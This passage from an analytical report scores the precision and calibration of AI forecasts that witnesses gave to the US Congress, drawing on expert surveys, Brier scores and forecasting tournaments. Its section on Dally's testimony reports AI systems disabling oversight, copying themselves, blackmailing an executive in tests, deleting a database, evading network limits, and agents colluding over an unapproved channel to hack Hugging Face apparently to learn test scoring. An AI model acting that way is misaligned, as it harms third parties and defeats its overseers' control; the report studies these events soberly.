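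But Marcus mentioned 50 years in passing, in an answer about jobs, and could have made the same point with 30 years or 80. When Blumenthal later asked him directly how soon self-aware or self-improving AI might arrive, he said it was "a bit hard to put timelines on them". Marcus did not mention AGI in his written answers that June. The figure looks more like an illustration than an estimate, though a senator had little reason to hear it that way.

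He clearly believed his blunter statement that "we're not that close" to AGI, but it is "not resolvable" because he didn't say how soon would count as "close" or what would count as reaching AGI.

### Definitions that are decades apart

The second omission matters more than it might seem. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on AI, asks them about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

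Researchers in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The gap between the two dates was still 56 years in the next survey, and the people who ran it don't know why it is so large. Perhaps "every task", in the first question, makes people think of software, while "every occupation", in the second, makes them think of nurses and plumbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys, along with the possibility that researchers optimistic about the field are more likely to end up in the sample.

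The surveys complicate any claim that Marcus was more skeptical than his colleagues. The 2022 survey, the most recent when he testified, gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2059 and of full automation of jobs by 2164. His date of 2073 is 14 years later than the first and 91 years earlier than the second. He was answering a question about jobs, so the second comparison is at least as fair as the first.

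The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter and more specific definition. The institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records), and defines AGI for them as a commercially available system that meets a detailed standard. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote on the same page instead describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating someone in the top tenth, so it is somewhat unclear which standard the survey's dates refer to.

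The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would arrive. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 percent, and gave 2050 as the median date if it happened. Newspapers tend to omit that condition. Combining the two answers gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The experts' conditional range was also wide, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

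Under a looser definition, a fair number of researchers think AGI is already here. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22 percent said AGI existed, another 24 percent expected it within two years, and only about 4 percent said it was impossible. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could move the 22 percent by about 8 points in either direction. Still, the looser definition must explain at least part of the gap between "already" and "2050", because it requires a system to be good at many things rather than excellent at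 every job.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra settled it

Whether human-level AI was distant became a public argument when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article (2026). ARC Prize, which had just confirmed Astra's near-perfect score on one version of its interactive test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

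ARC Prize's position is easy to defend because people can solve every environment in the test, so a system that fails lacks something people have. Passing the test shows only that a system doesn't lack that particular thing. The same model failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees, which would rule it out under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI. In a September 2026 interview with the French magazine Alliancy, LeCun still said that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Many researchers partly agree with him. In the Cybernews poll, 52 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 19 percent thought current methods were enough.

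### How informed estimates moved

The AI Impacts surveys are the longest series based on broadly similar questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of each.

| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
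| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when researchers had their first year with ChatGPT. The Senate hearings took place during that year, so witnesses were giving dates while researchers in their field were revising theirs faster than they ever had in these surveys.

The 2024 figure comes from 1,580 researchers who had published at six leading venues, about 10 percent of those invited. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before nearly all the progress in agents that this report has described. The survey's organizers think the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less.

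The shift since 2022 looks less impressive over a longer period. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about a similar milestone. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of reaching it by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The groups and wording differ, but researchers' forecasts have returned to about where those earlier forecasts were.

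Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and the site combines them, expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026 about 1,900 of them put the first general AI system at October 2032. Set beside the surveys, the estimates look like this:

| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
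| Metaculus, July 2026 | the first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | machines can do every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | people could automate every occupation | 2098 |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that, in recent years, every group had come to expect AGI sooner. It also concluded that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable, and that they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

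We can already check at least one forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its experts how long a software task an AI system could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its chart with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

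The same experts gave even odds of the horizon reaching eight hours by 2030. Even if it doubled only every seven months, its average rate from 2019 to 2025, it would grow from three hours to eight by early 2027. This doesn't prove that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, because the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on whichever occupation takes AI longest, and a trend in software is weak evidence about that. But the experts do seem to have been too cautious about the one thing that has since become measurable, which is a reason to doubt their later dates too.

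Judged by the surveys, Marcus's 50 years was within the normal range of expert guesses in May 2023, but would now look late for machines that can do every task, though still early for the automation of every occupation. Bengio's "two decades" has moved from the short end of the surveys to the middle. These survey answers are opinions, mostly from people who were watching the same products as Marcus, so they don't show that he was wrong to say AGI wasn't close.

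### AI's share of AI research

Marcus said that much more self-improvement might come in 2 years or in 20, and the leading companies now publish relevant figures.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale of AI involvement in research work, from AL0 (none) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic estimates that more than 90 percent of its work on developing AI is at AL3 or above, where AI at least "collaborates". By Anthropic's count, the share that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In November Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code the company was adding to its products and tools. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

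These are large changes, but each company measured its own, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI's figure counts the time the agents spend running, so an agent that spends three days on a failed experiment adds three days to the total.

AI can also do a large share of the work without speeding up research by the same amount. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of the time on a research project, and AI cuts that time by 90 percent. People still have to choose the questions, wait for experiments and decide what the results mean, which takes 60 percent of the original time. The code takes another 4 percent, so the project takes 64 percent as long as before. The researchers get through projects about 56 percent faster, even though AI now writes nearly all their code.

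That may be why Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, despite the share of work Claude was doing. Two months later, it announced that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Judged by the pace of progress, the self-improvement that worries people, in which each model speeds up the development of the next, had not clearly begun, but Anthropic thought it might begin soon.

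Marcus's "2 years" ended in May 2025, before any of these figures. Claude was presumably leading less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research on the scoring date, because that was still true in February. "A lot more" self-improvement took a little over three years, near the short end of his range, if it means what Anthropic measured in August 2026, but it hasn't happened if it means a system that improves itself without people. Researchers disagree about which has occurred. In the poll that Playtech describes, 26 percent said that recursive self-improvement already existed, and 35 percent thought it was between three and 25 years away.

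His remark was therefore "not resolvable" in 2025 and still is. He deserves some credit for allowing for a short timeline when he could have sounded more skeptical. His view that the change depended on new paradigms has held up less well. The systems now writing Anthropic's code descend directly from the ones he was criticizing, unless reasoning models count as a new paradigm.

### Two claims in Dally's testimony

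Dally's line about science fiction was true in a narrow sense, since no uncontrollable AGI existed in September 2023. Bengio and Russell, who had warned the same subcommittee seven weeks earlier, had not claimed that one did. In this sense the line described the present, so it required no foresight.

Dally claimed more broadly that humans will always decide how much power to cede to AI models, because a program can affect only what people connect it to.

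That conclusion depends on people knowing what they have connected. On a computer network, one machine can reach thousands of others, and software flaws open routes nobody intended. Security researchers had been finding such routes for decades before language models existed. A program that can look for them may have access its owner never decided to give it.

Senator Hawley did not press Dally in his written follow-up to say what "always" covered. Dally's answers to Hawley in *Questions for the Record* are about Taiwan, semiconductors and American leadership in AI.

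His advice to hold back the most powerful models until they were "doing exactly what we want them to do" also has a weakness, because it applies only at release. A company has to run a model, often with tools and in many copies, before it can decide whether the model is safe to release.

### Mostly tests, until 2026

Up to the scoring date, the evidence against Dally's broad claim came mainly from experiments. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, reported that some leading models would try to disable oversight or copy themselves to another server when a test scenario gave them a strong goal and a reason to think their developers would interfere with it. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a simulated company, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced.

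Results like these are evidence about whether a model would try to exceed its limits, but they don't show much about whether it could succeed, because the servers and the executive were fictional. Critics also objected that the researchers had built the scenarios to leave the model few other options. Dally could have accepted every result and replied that people still controlled what the models were connected to.

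The Replit agent did delete a customer's database, but the case is fairly consistent with his claim that people grant AI systems their power. Somebody had given the agent access to the database, and the agent misused it.

On 31 December 2025, then, the narrow claim was borne out and the broad one, which has no end date, was "not yet due".

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents probably attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and moved to contain them. Insider.gr reports that the researchers running the test had not known of the agents' involvement.

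OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic also said that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, in incidents dating back to April. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

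There is a good case that these incidents do not refute Dally's position. The agents were not AGI by any demanding definition. People started the test, told the agents to practice hacking and were able to shut them down. If METR is right about their aim, the agents carried out the attack to get a better score on a test. Hugging Face stayed in business, and by September Nvidia, Dally's employer, had confirmed that it was buying the company. In Anthropic's case, the staff who configured the tests were partly at fault, so one could say that people accidentally gave the models their access.

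No person had decided that OpenAI's agents should have access to Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to isolate them, which is the kind of limit Dally was relying on when he said that connections determine what an AI can do, but the isolation failed. There was also no human in the loop in any useful sense, because the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible. OpenAI could switch the agents off, but only after it knew that it needed to.

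The second argument is stronger, at least against what Dally said. He claimed that people would always decide how much power AI gets, and he didn't limit this to AGI, permanent losses or cases in which the AI seeks power for its own sake. He could still reply that OpenAI chose to run the agents in the first place, but that reply depends on reading his claim so loosely that even a catastrophe would fit it.

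| Dally's claim | 31 December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable AGI is science fiction, not reality | borne out, as a description | no change |
| Humans will always decide how much power to cede | not yet due | wrong |
| AI models will never seize power by themselves | not yet due | no change |

The last row stays open because a break-in lasting a few days is not a seizure of power.

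The change in the middle row came from a few incidents at two companies. They show that agents can take access that nobody gave them, but not how likely people are to lose control for good. The best evidence on that question is still opinion, and many researchers took the idea seriously even before the incidents. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version of the question had doubled in a year, from 5 percent to 10 percent.

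Asked about the next 30 years, 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, and 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Marcus ranked these dangers in much the same order in his Senate testimony. He tied long-term risk to machines with a "larger footprint on the world", which the agents of 2026 have.

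## Which side was more precise and better calibrated

Precision is easier to compare than calibration because anyone can score it from the transcript alone. Scoring calibration requires probabilities, which almost no witness gave, and outcomes, many of which are still years away.

### Twelve claims on one scale

The table covers six forecasts from each side that witnesses made to Congress about AI's abilities, timing or control. The precision score is out of five.

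| Side | Witness | Claim | Precision | 31 December 2025 | December 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | Marcus | AI will hallucinate medical advice | 2 | borne out | no change |
| Skeptical | Marcus | AGI is "not that close" | 1 | not resolvable | no change |
| Skeptical | Marcus | AGI in "maybe" 50 years | 2 | not yet due | no change |
| Skeptical | Marcus | By 2043, the AI of 2023 will look poor at planning and reasoning | 2 | partly borne out | no change |
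| Skeptical | Dally | Humans will always decide how much power to cede | 2 | not yet due | wrong |
| Skeptical | Dally | AI will never seize power by itself | 2 | not yet due | no change |
| Warning | Amodei | Substantial risk of AI supplying every missing step for a biological attack | 4 | partly borne out | no change |
| Warning | Bengio | Human-level AI within two decades, possibly a few years | 3 | not yet due | no change |
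| Warning | Bengio | Loss of control could emerge in a few years | 1 | not resolvable | no change |
| Warning | Russell | AI will produce most US economic output | 3 | not yet due | no change |
| Warning | Altman | AGI "may take a long time" | 1 | not resolvable | no change |
| Warning | Saunders | AGI is plausible in as little as three years | 2 | not yet due | no change |

The warning witnesses were slightly more precise, averaging 2.3 against the skeptics' 1.8. Amodei's claim accounts for much of the gap, and without it the warning average is 2.0. No witness earned the mark for probability.

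Another scorer could reasonably get a different gap. Dally's claims get the mark for a date because "always" and "never" cover every date. Without that mark, the skeptics' average would fall to 1.5. But one exception would refute either claim, and a scorer who accepted that as a threshold would raise the average to 2.2. Bengio's phrase "most cognitive tasks" sets a threshold for human-level AI but doesn't specify which tasks count. A scorer who also gave him the mark for a measure would raise the warning average to 2.5.

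The averages depend about as much on which claims were included as on how they were scored. LeCun is not included because he described AI's abilities in 2023 without forecasting them. Two claims that don't fit neatly on either side are also left out: Marcus's remark that much more self-improvement might come in 2 years or 20, and Russell's doubt that scaling alone would produce AGI. Altman's statement about GPT-5 scored four but was left out because it concerned his own company's plans. Including it would raise the warning average to 2.6. Marcus supplied four of the six skeptical claims, so the skeptics' average mostly reflects his way of talking.

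By the end of 2025, events had settled only three of the 12 claims, and none of those three was wrong. Dally's claim is the only one judged wrong since then, partly because a single event could refute it.

### Describing the present and saying "could"

Some critics complain that the skeptics get credit for pointing out faults everyone can already see, while others object that the warning witnesses make claims about what "could" happen, which are never wrong.

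As of the scoring date, two of the six skeptical claims in the table were at least partly borne out. Marcus, Dally and LeCun also made four descriptive statements, about unreliability, uncontrollable AGI, reasoning and the distance from human intelligence, all of which were true in 2023. Counting these as successes would improve the skeptics' record to six out of ten without adding any predictions, and the complaint about skeptics would then be serious.

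True descriptions can also go out of date quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* points out that later models soon fixed most of the specific flaws in GPT that Marcus had listed. Marcus replied that models had become more likely to get any given example right, but that the underlying problem remained. Both may be right, but a list of examples can't settle the matter, because fixing a listed flaw makes the list outdated without counting against the general claim.

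The complaint about "could" applies to five of the six warning claims, which contain "could", "may", "possibly", "plausible" or "risk". Only Russell said flatly that something would happen. Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out specific hypotheses is valuable even if any one of them is unlikely.

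When a witness says something "could" happen, the Brier score, where lower is better, depends on what probability the scorer assigns to the word. In Tetlock's slides, people took "it could happen" to mean anything from 2 to 56 percent. If the event happens, the witness scores 0.19 at 56 percent and 0.96 at 2 percent. If it doesn't, the witness scores 0.31 at 56 percent and almost 0 at 2 percent. A friendly scorer who waits for the outcome can therefore make any witness who said "could" look good. Scorers can prevent this by choosing the probability beforehand. At 29 percent, the middle of the range, the witness scores 0.50 if the event happens and 0.08 if it doesn't.

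Witnesses who hedge also get less credit for their better forecasts. In his written testimony, Bengio said that he and LeCun thought AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning, while Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably known already. Bengio added that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough" on the missing pieces. OpenAI released its first reasoning model 14 months later. His statement would have been just as correct if the breakthrough had taken 20 years, so he gets less credit for what looks like foresight.

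Russell's best forecast may have been implicit in a recommendation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use "if systems break into other computers or replicate themselves". Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was the kind of event he wanted the law to cover, but he gets no credit for predicting it because he never said that a break-in would happen.

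Giving a date doesn't help much if the event is vague. Nine days after his Senate testimony, Bengio (2023) told a federal advisory committee in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* that misuse of AI would directly threaten democracy and national security in an estimated one to three years. That window closed in August 2026, but people could still argue about whether a "direct threat" had appeared, because a threat can exist without visible damage.

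The rules used here therefore remove most of the advantage of describing the present, and they neither credit nor penalize claims that something "could" happen. The warning witnesses still have some protection, because no event comparable to the Hugging Face break-in, which made one of Dally's claims wrong, could have made Bengio's "could emerge" wrong. It is probably fairest to treat Dally's error as partly a result of his making a definite claim.

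### Turning words into probabilities

To compare the two sides' calibration, a scorer has to supply the missing probabilities. Marcus's estimate of 50 years and Bengio's range for advanced AI are the easiest to convert to probabilities because both are numerical. The readings below are this report's own, and neither man has endorsed them.

Suppose Marcus meant 50 years as a median, and each year AGI has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't already. The probability of AGI within t years is then 1 − 0.5^(t/50). The chance is about 1.4 percent in each year, and the cumulative probability is 3.6 percent by the end of 2025 and 13 percent by mid-2033.

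Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which is not sworn testimony, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.

A lognormal distribution is a natural choice for a waiting time like this because it has no negative values and has a long tail of late dates. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the median is the square root of 5 × 20, or 10 years. The spread of the logarithm is ln(20/5) divided by 2 × 1.96, or about 0.35.

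| By | Marcus's 50 years | Bengio's interval |
|---|---|---|
| end of 2025 | 3.6% | less than 0.01% |
| mid-2028 | 7% | 2.5% |
| mid-2033 | 13% | 50% |
| mid-2043 | 24% | 97.5% |

On these readings, Marcus, the skeptic, gave advanced AI a higher chance of arriving by the end of 2025 than Bengio did, and his probability stays higher until about mid-2029. This follows from the assumptions and is little evidence of what Marcus believed. The constant yearly chance assumed for him puts some probability on even the first year, however distant the median is, whereas Bengio's interval nearly rules out the first few years.

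If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, Marcus's Brier score is 0.001 and Bengio's is almost 0. Both scores are excellent, and the difference is too small to be meaningful. Nearly anyone who thought AGI was unlikely within 31 months would have scored about as well.

Even the order of the two scores depends on which of Bengio's statements one uses. If his sworn estimate of "a few years to a couple of decades" means an 80 percent chance of arrival in 3 to 20 years, the same method gives about a 6 percent chance by the end of 2025 and a Brier score of about 0.004, slightly worse than Marcus's. Both the 80 percent figure and the reading of "a few" as three are arbitrary.

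Marcus's and Bengio's forecasts for mid-2033 differ enough that the outcome will favor one of them. Bengio gave even odds, so he will score 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived by then. Marcus will score 0.76 if it has and 0.02 if it hasn't. For now, Bengio's forecast is the better choice for someone who thinks the chance of AGI by that date is above about 32 percent, the midpoint between Marcus's 13 and Bengio's 50, and Marcus's is better for someone who thinks it is lower. This assumes that they were talking about the same thing, though Marcus said "AGI" and Bengio said "superhuman intelligence".

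Bengio also wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his range, which used to be 20 to 100 years. Treated the same way, the old range has a median of about 45 years, close to Marcus's 50. The two men's estimates in 2023 therefore differed by about as much as Bengio's own estimate had changed after he saw ChatGPT. They may have disagreed mainly about how much one surprising product should change a forecast.

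Two numbers from two people are too few to establish anyone's calibration, and adding the rest of the table wouldn't help much, because all the witnesses in it together had only three settled forecasts by the scoring date. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 30 to 40 settled forecasts to reliably distinguish a well-calibrated witness from one who gives every forecast 80 percent when only 60 percent of the events happen.

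### Marcus's larger record outside Congress

Marcus's published writing provides a much larger sample, though none of it is testimony. The biggest collection of his claims is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt (2026). davegoldblatt had AI models extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, then score each claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Claude and ChatGPT ran separate analyses, which davegoldblatt then reconciled.

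Marcus was more right than wrong on the claims that the models could check. He did best with specific, technical claims, such as those that pointed to a particular fault in an AI system. The two analyses agreed most clearly about his claims on security vulnerabilities and his predictions of a financial bubble. Hacker News commenters, in a thread copied by frontpage, took the project to show that he was right about the faults and wrong about the crash.

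The scoring has serious weaknesses, some of which davegoldblatt acknowledged in the thread. No person verified the verdicts. Language models were judging claims about language models, and he had no good answer to the objection that this was circular. The ChatGPT analysis grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents published by AI companies, which are unlikely to confirm that their own products are bad. The main analysis, by Claude, relied on the model's judgment and has no published table of evidence, so readers can't trace its verdicts to sources.

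Another problem is that each claim counts separately, even when it repeats an earlier one. If the 164 themes cover the whole collection, Marcus made about 14 claims on each. Someone who writes every week that chatbots still hallucinate will be right every week, but those claims are far from independent. The collection may therefore hold closer to 164 pieces of evidence than 2,218. One reader suggested linking claims that support each other, so that a true remark about a bug would count for less if Marcus had used it to support a false conclusion.

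Marcus's seven predictions for 2024, made in March of that year, are a smaller and cleaner test. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for OpenAI's o3. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI and rationality, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted 2024 better.

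| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
| No massive advance: no GPT-5, or a disappointing one | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of 7, less than half of what Marcus gave himself, though Habryka thought 4 would also be reasonable. Most of the dispute concerned wording. Habryka counted more than 20 models at GPT-4's level, considered reasoning models a massive advance, and thought companies were adopting AI faster than almost any earlier technology. Marcus replied that trying a product is not the same as adopting it, and that Habryka had been uncharitable.

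Marcus has a strong case on GPT-5, which he had named as his yardstick. It did not appear in 2024, though many people had expected it to. In January 2024 one prediction market gave it a 76 percent chance of appearing before the end of the year, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.58. But Marcus mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses. His headline prediction was "no massive advance", which failed when o1 arrived that September, so his forecast as a whole is best described as partly borne out.

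The inversion test is useful because it requires a scorer to state what would have counted as failure, but it is less neutral than it looks because someone has to choose how to word the opposite forecast. Habryka's opposite of "modest" adoption was adoption either close to zero or among the fastest in US history. A year of fast but unremarkable adoption would have fitted neither the forecast nor its opposite.

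Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence, which is as close as he came to giving probabilities. One of the 17 high-confidence predictions was that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. That prediction earns at least four marks for precision, more than anything he told the Senate. The setting apparently contributed as much as his habits to his vagueness in May 2023.

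His high-confidence predictions included no AGI in 2025, continued hallucinations, continued mistakes in reasoning, and agents that remained far from reliable outside narrow uses. All four held. He did worse with his medium-confidence prediction that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's had roughly tripled by October. A well-calibrated forecaster would also do better at high confidence than at medium. But most of his high-confidence predictions were that an existing problem would continue or that a dramatic event would not happen within 12 months, and such predictions usually come true.

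In the same post, Marcus conceded that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" and that AI-generated misinformation had spread as he warned but done less harm than he feared. In his Senate testimony, he had been as confident about the harm from persuasive lies as he was about AI's unreliability, so his warnings about harm may have been less well calibrated than his doubts about reliability.

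### When the warnings are precise

*AI 2027* gives some idea of how well the warning side would do if it gave numbers and dates. Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues published it in April 2025, and it describes AI progress through 2027, ending in either catastrophe or a narrow escape. According to AXRP, its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, so it was roughly a central forecast for him rather than a worst case.

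In early 2026, AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the AI 2027 scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and arrive in May 2029. The real delay could be longer or shorter, because the scenario assumes that AI will increasingly speed up its own development.

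The 65 percent combines measures that moved at very different rates. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The figure for how much AI was speeding up AI research was only 17 percent, mainly because the starting estimate had been too high, which makes later progress look small even if the later estimate is right. AI Futures Project explained that it had published before the results of METR's trial came out, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, it thought the speed-up had reached about the level it had originally estimated for early 2025.

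Although the graders were assessing their own work and might have been generous, they reported that the central claim about speed had been too aggressive. Most forecasters on either side have not done as much. This result counts against the scenario's timing but does not clearly support the skeptics, since progress at 65 percent of an extremely fast pace is still very fast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that forecasters as a whole also predicted slightly too much progress, though not by enough to justify much change in their views. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes one set of forecasts registered in December 2024 that was somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue.

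However, benchmark scores can't fully distinguish the two sides. Epoch AI notes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability can expect fast progress on them and still expect AGI to take a long time. Such a person could forecast every score correctly and be badly wrong about AGI, or misjudge the scores and be right about AGI.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since made a bolder forecast than he gave the senators, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction would be better if it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. Redwood, which also works on the dangers of advanced AI, put the chance of that happening by then at around 6 percent. The sides in the Senate hearings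 therefore don't reliably show who disagrees about dates.

### A tournament with recorded probabilities

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters on both sides had to give probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and rewarded the 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

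Both groups badly underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
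| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no event, these probabilities give average Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The experts were much less wrong, but both groups did worse than a forecast of 50 percent every time, which would have scored 0.25.

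The four failures are not independent. The rapid improvement of language models drove all four results, so a forecaster who missed it would have missed on every row. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

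Earlier AI forecasting contests produced a similar result. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated scores on tests such as MATH. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt did best.

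The direction of the error seems to depend on when people made their forecasts. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated the speed of progress, and those in late 2024 and early 2025 somewhat overestimated it. The hearings fell between these periods. A witness who had relied on the expert consensus of 2022 would probably have told Congress to expect too little progress, at least on benchmarks. The skeptical witnesses' caution about dates therefore looks more sensible than a confident forecast of slow progress would have been. This also supports Bengio's decision to shorten his range.

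Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events, which did not happen. Marcus's successful predictions for 2025 should be discounted for the same reason, because a rule of predicting nothing dramatic that year would have got most of them right.

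The institute also looked for a link between accuracy and concern about catastrophe. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who were good at forecasting the near future were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

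This is the best available evidence on whether a good record on small questions is a reason to trust a witness on large ones, and it suggests that it is a weak reason. Marcus isn't a better guide to extinction because he was right about hallucinations, nor would Bengio be if he were right that AI would improve quickly. Still, 38 questions spread over several fields could easily be too few to detect a modest link, and the participants had chosen to spend months on existential risk, so they may not resemble congressional witnesses.

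The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.
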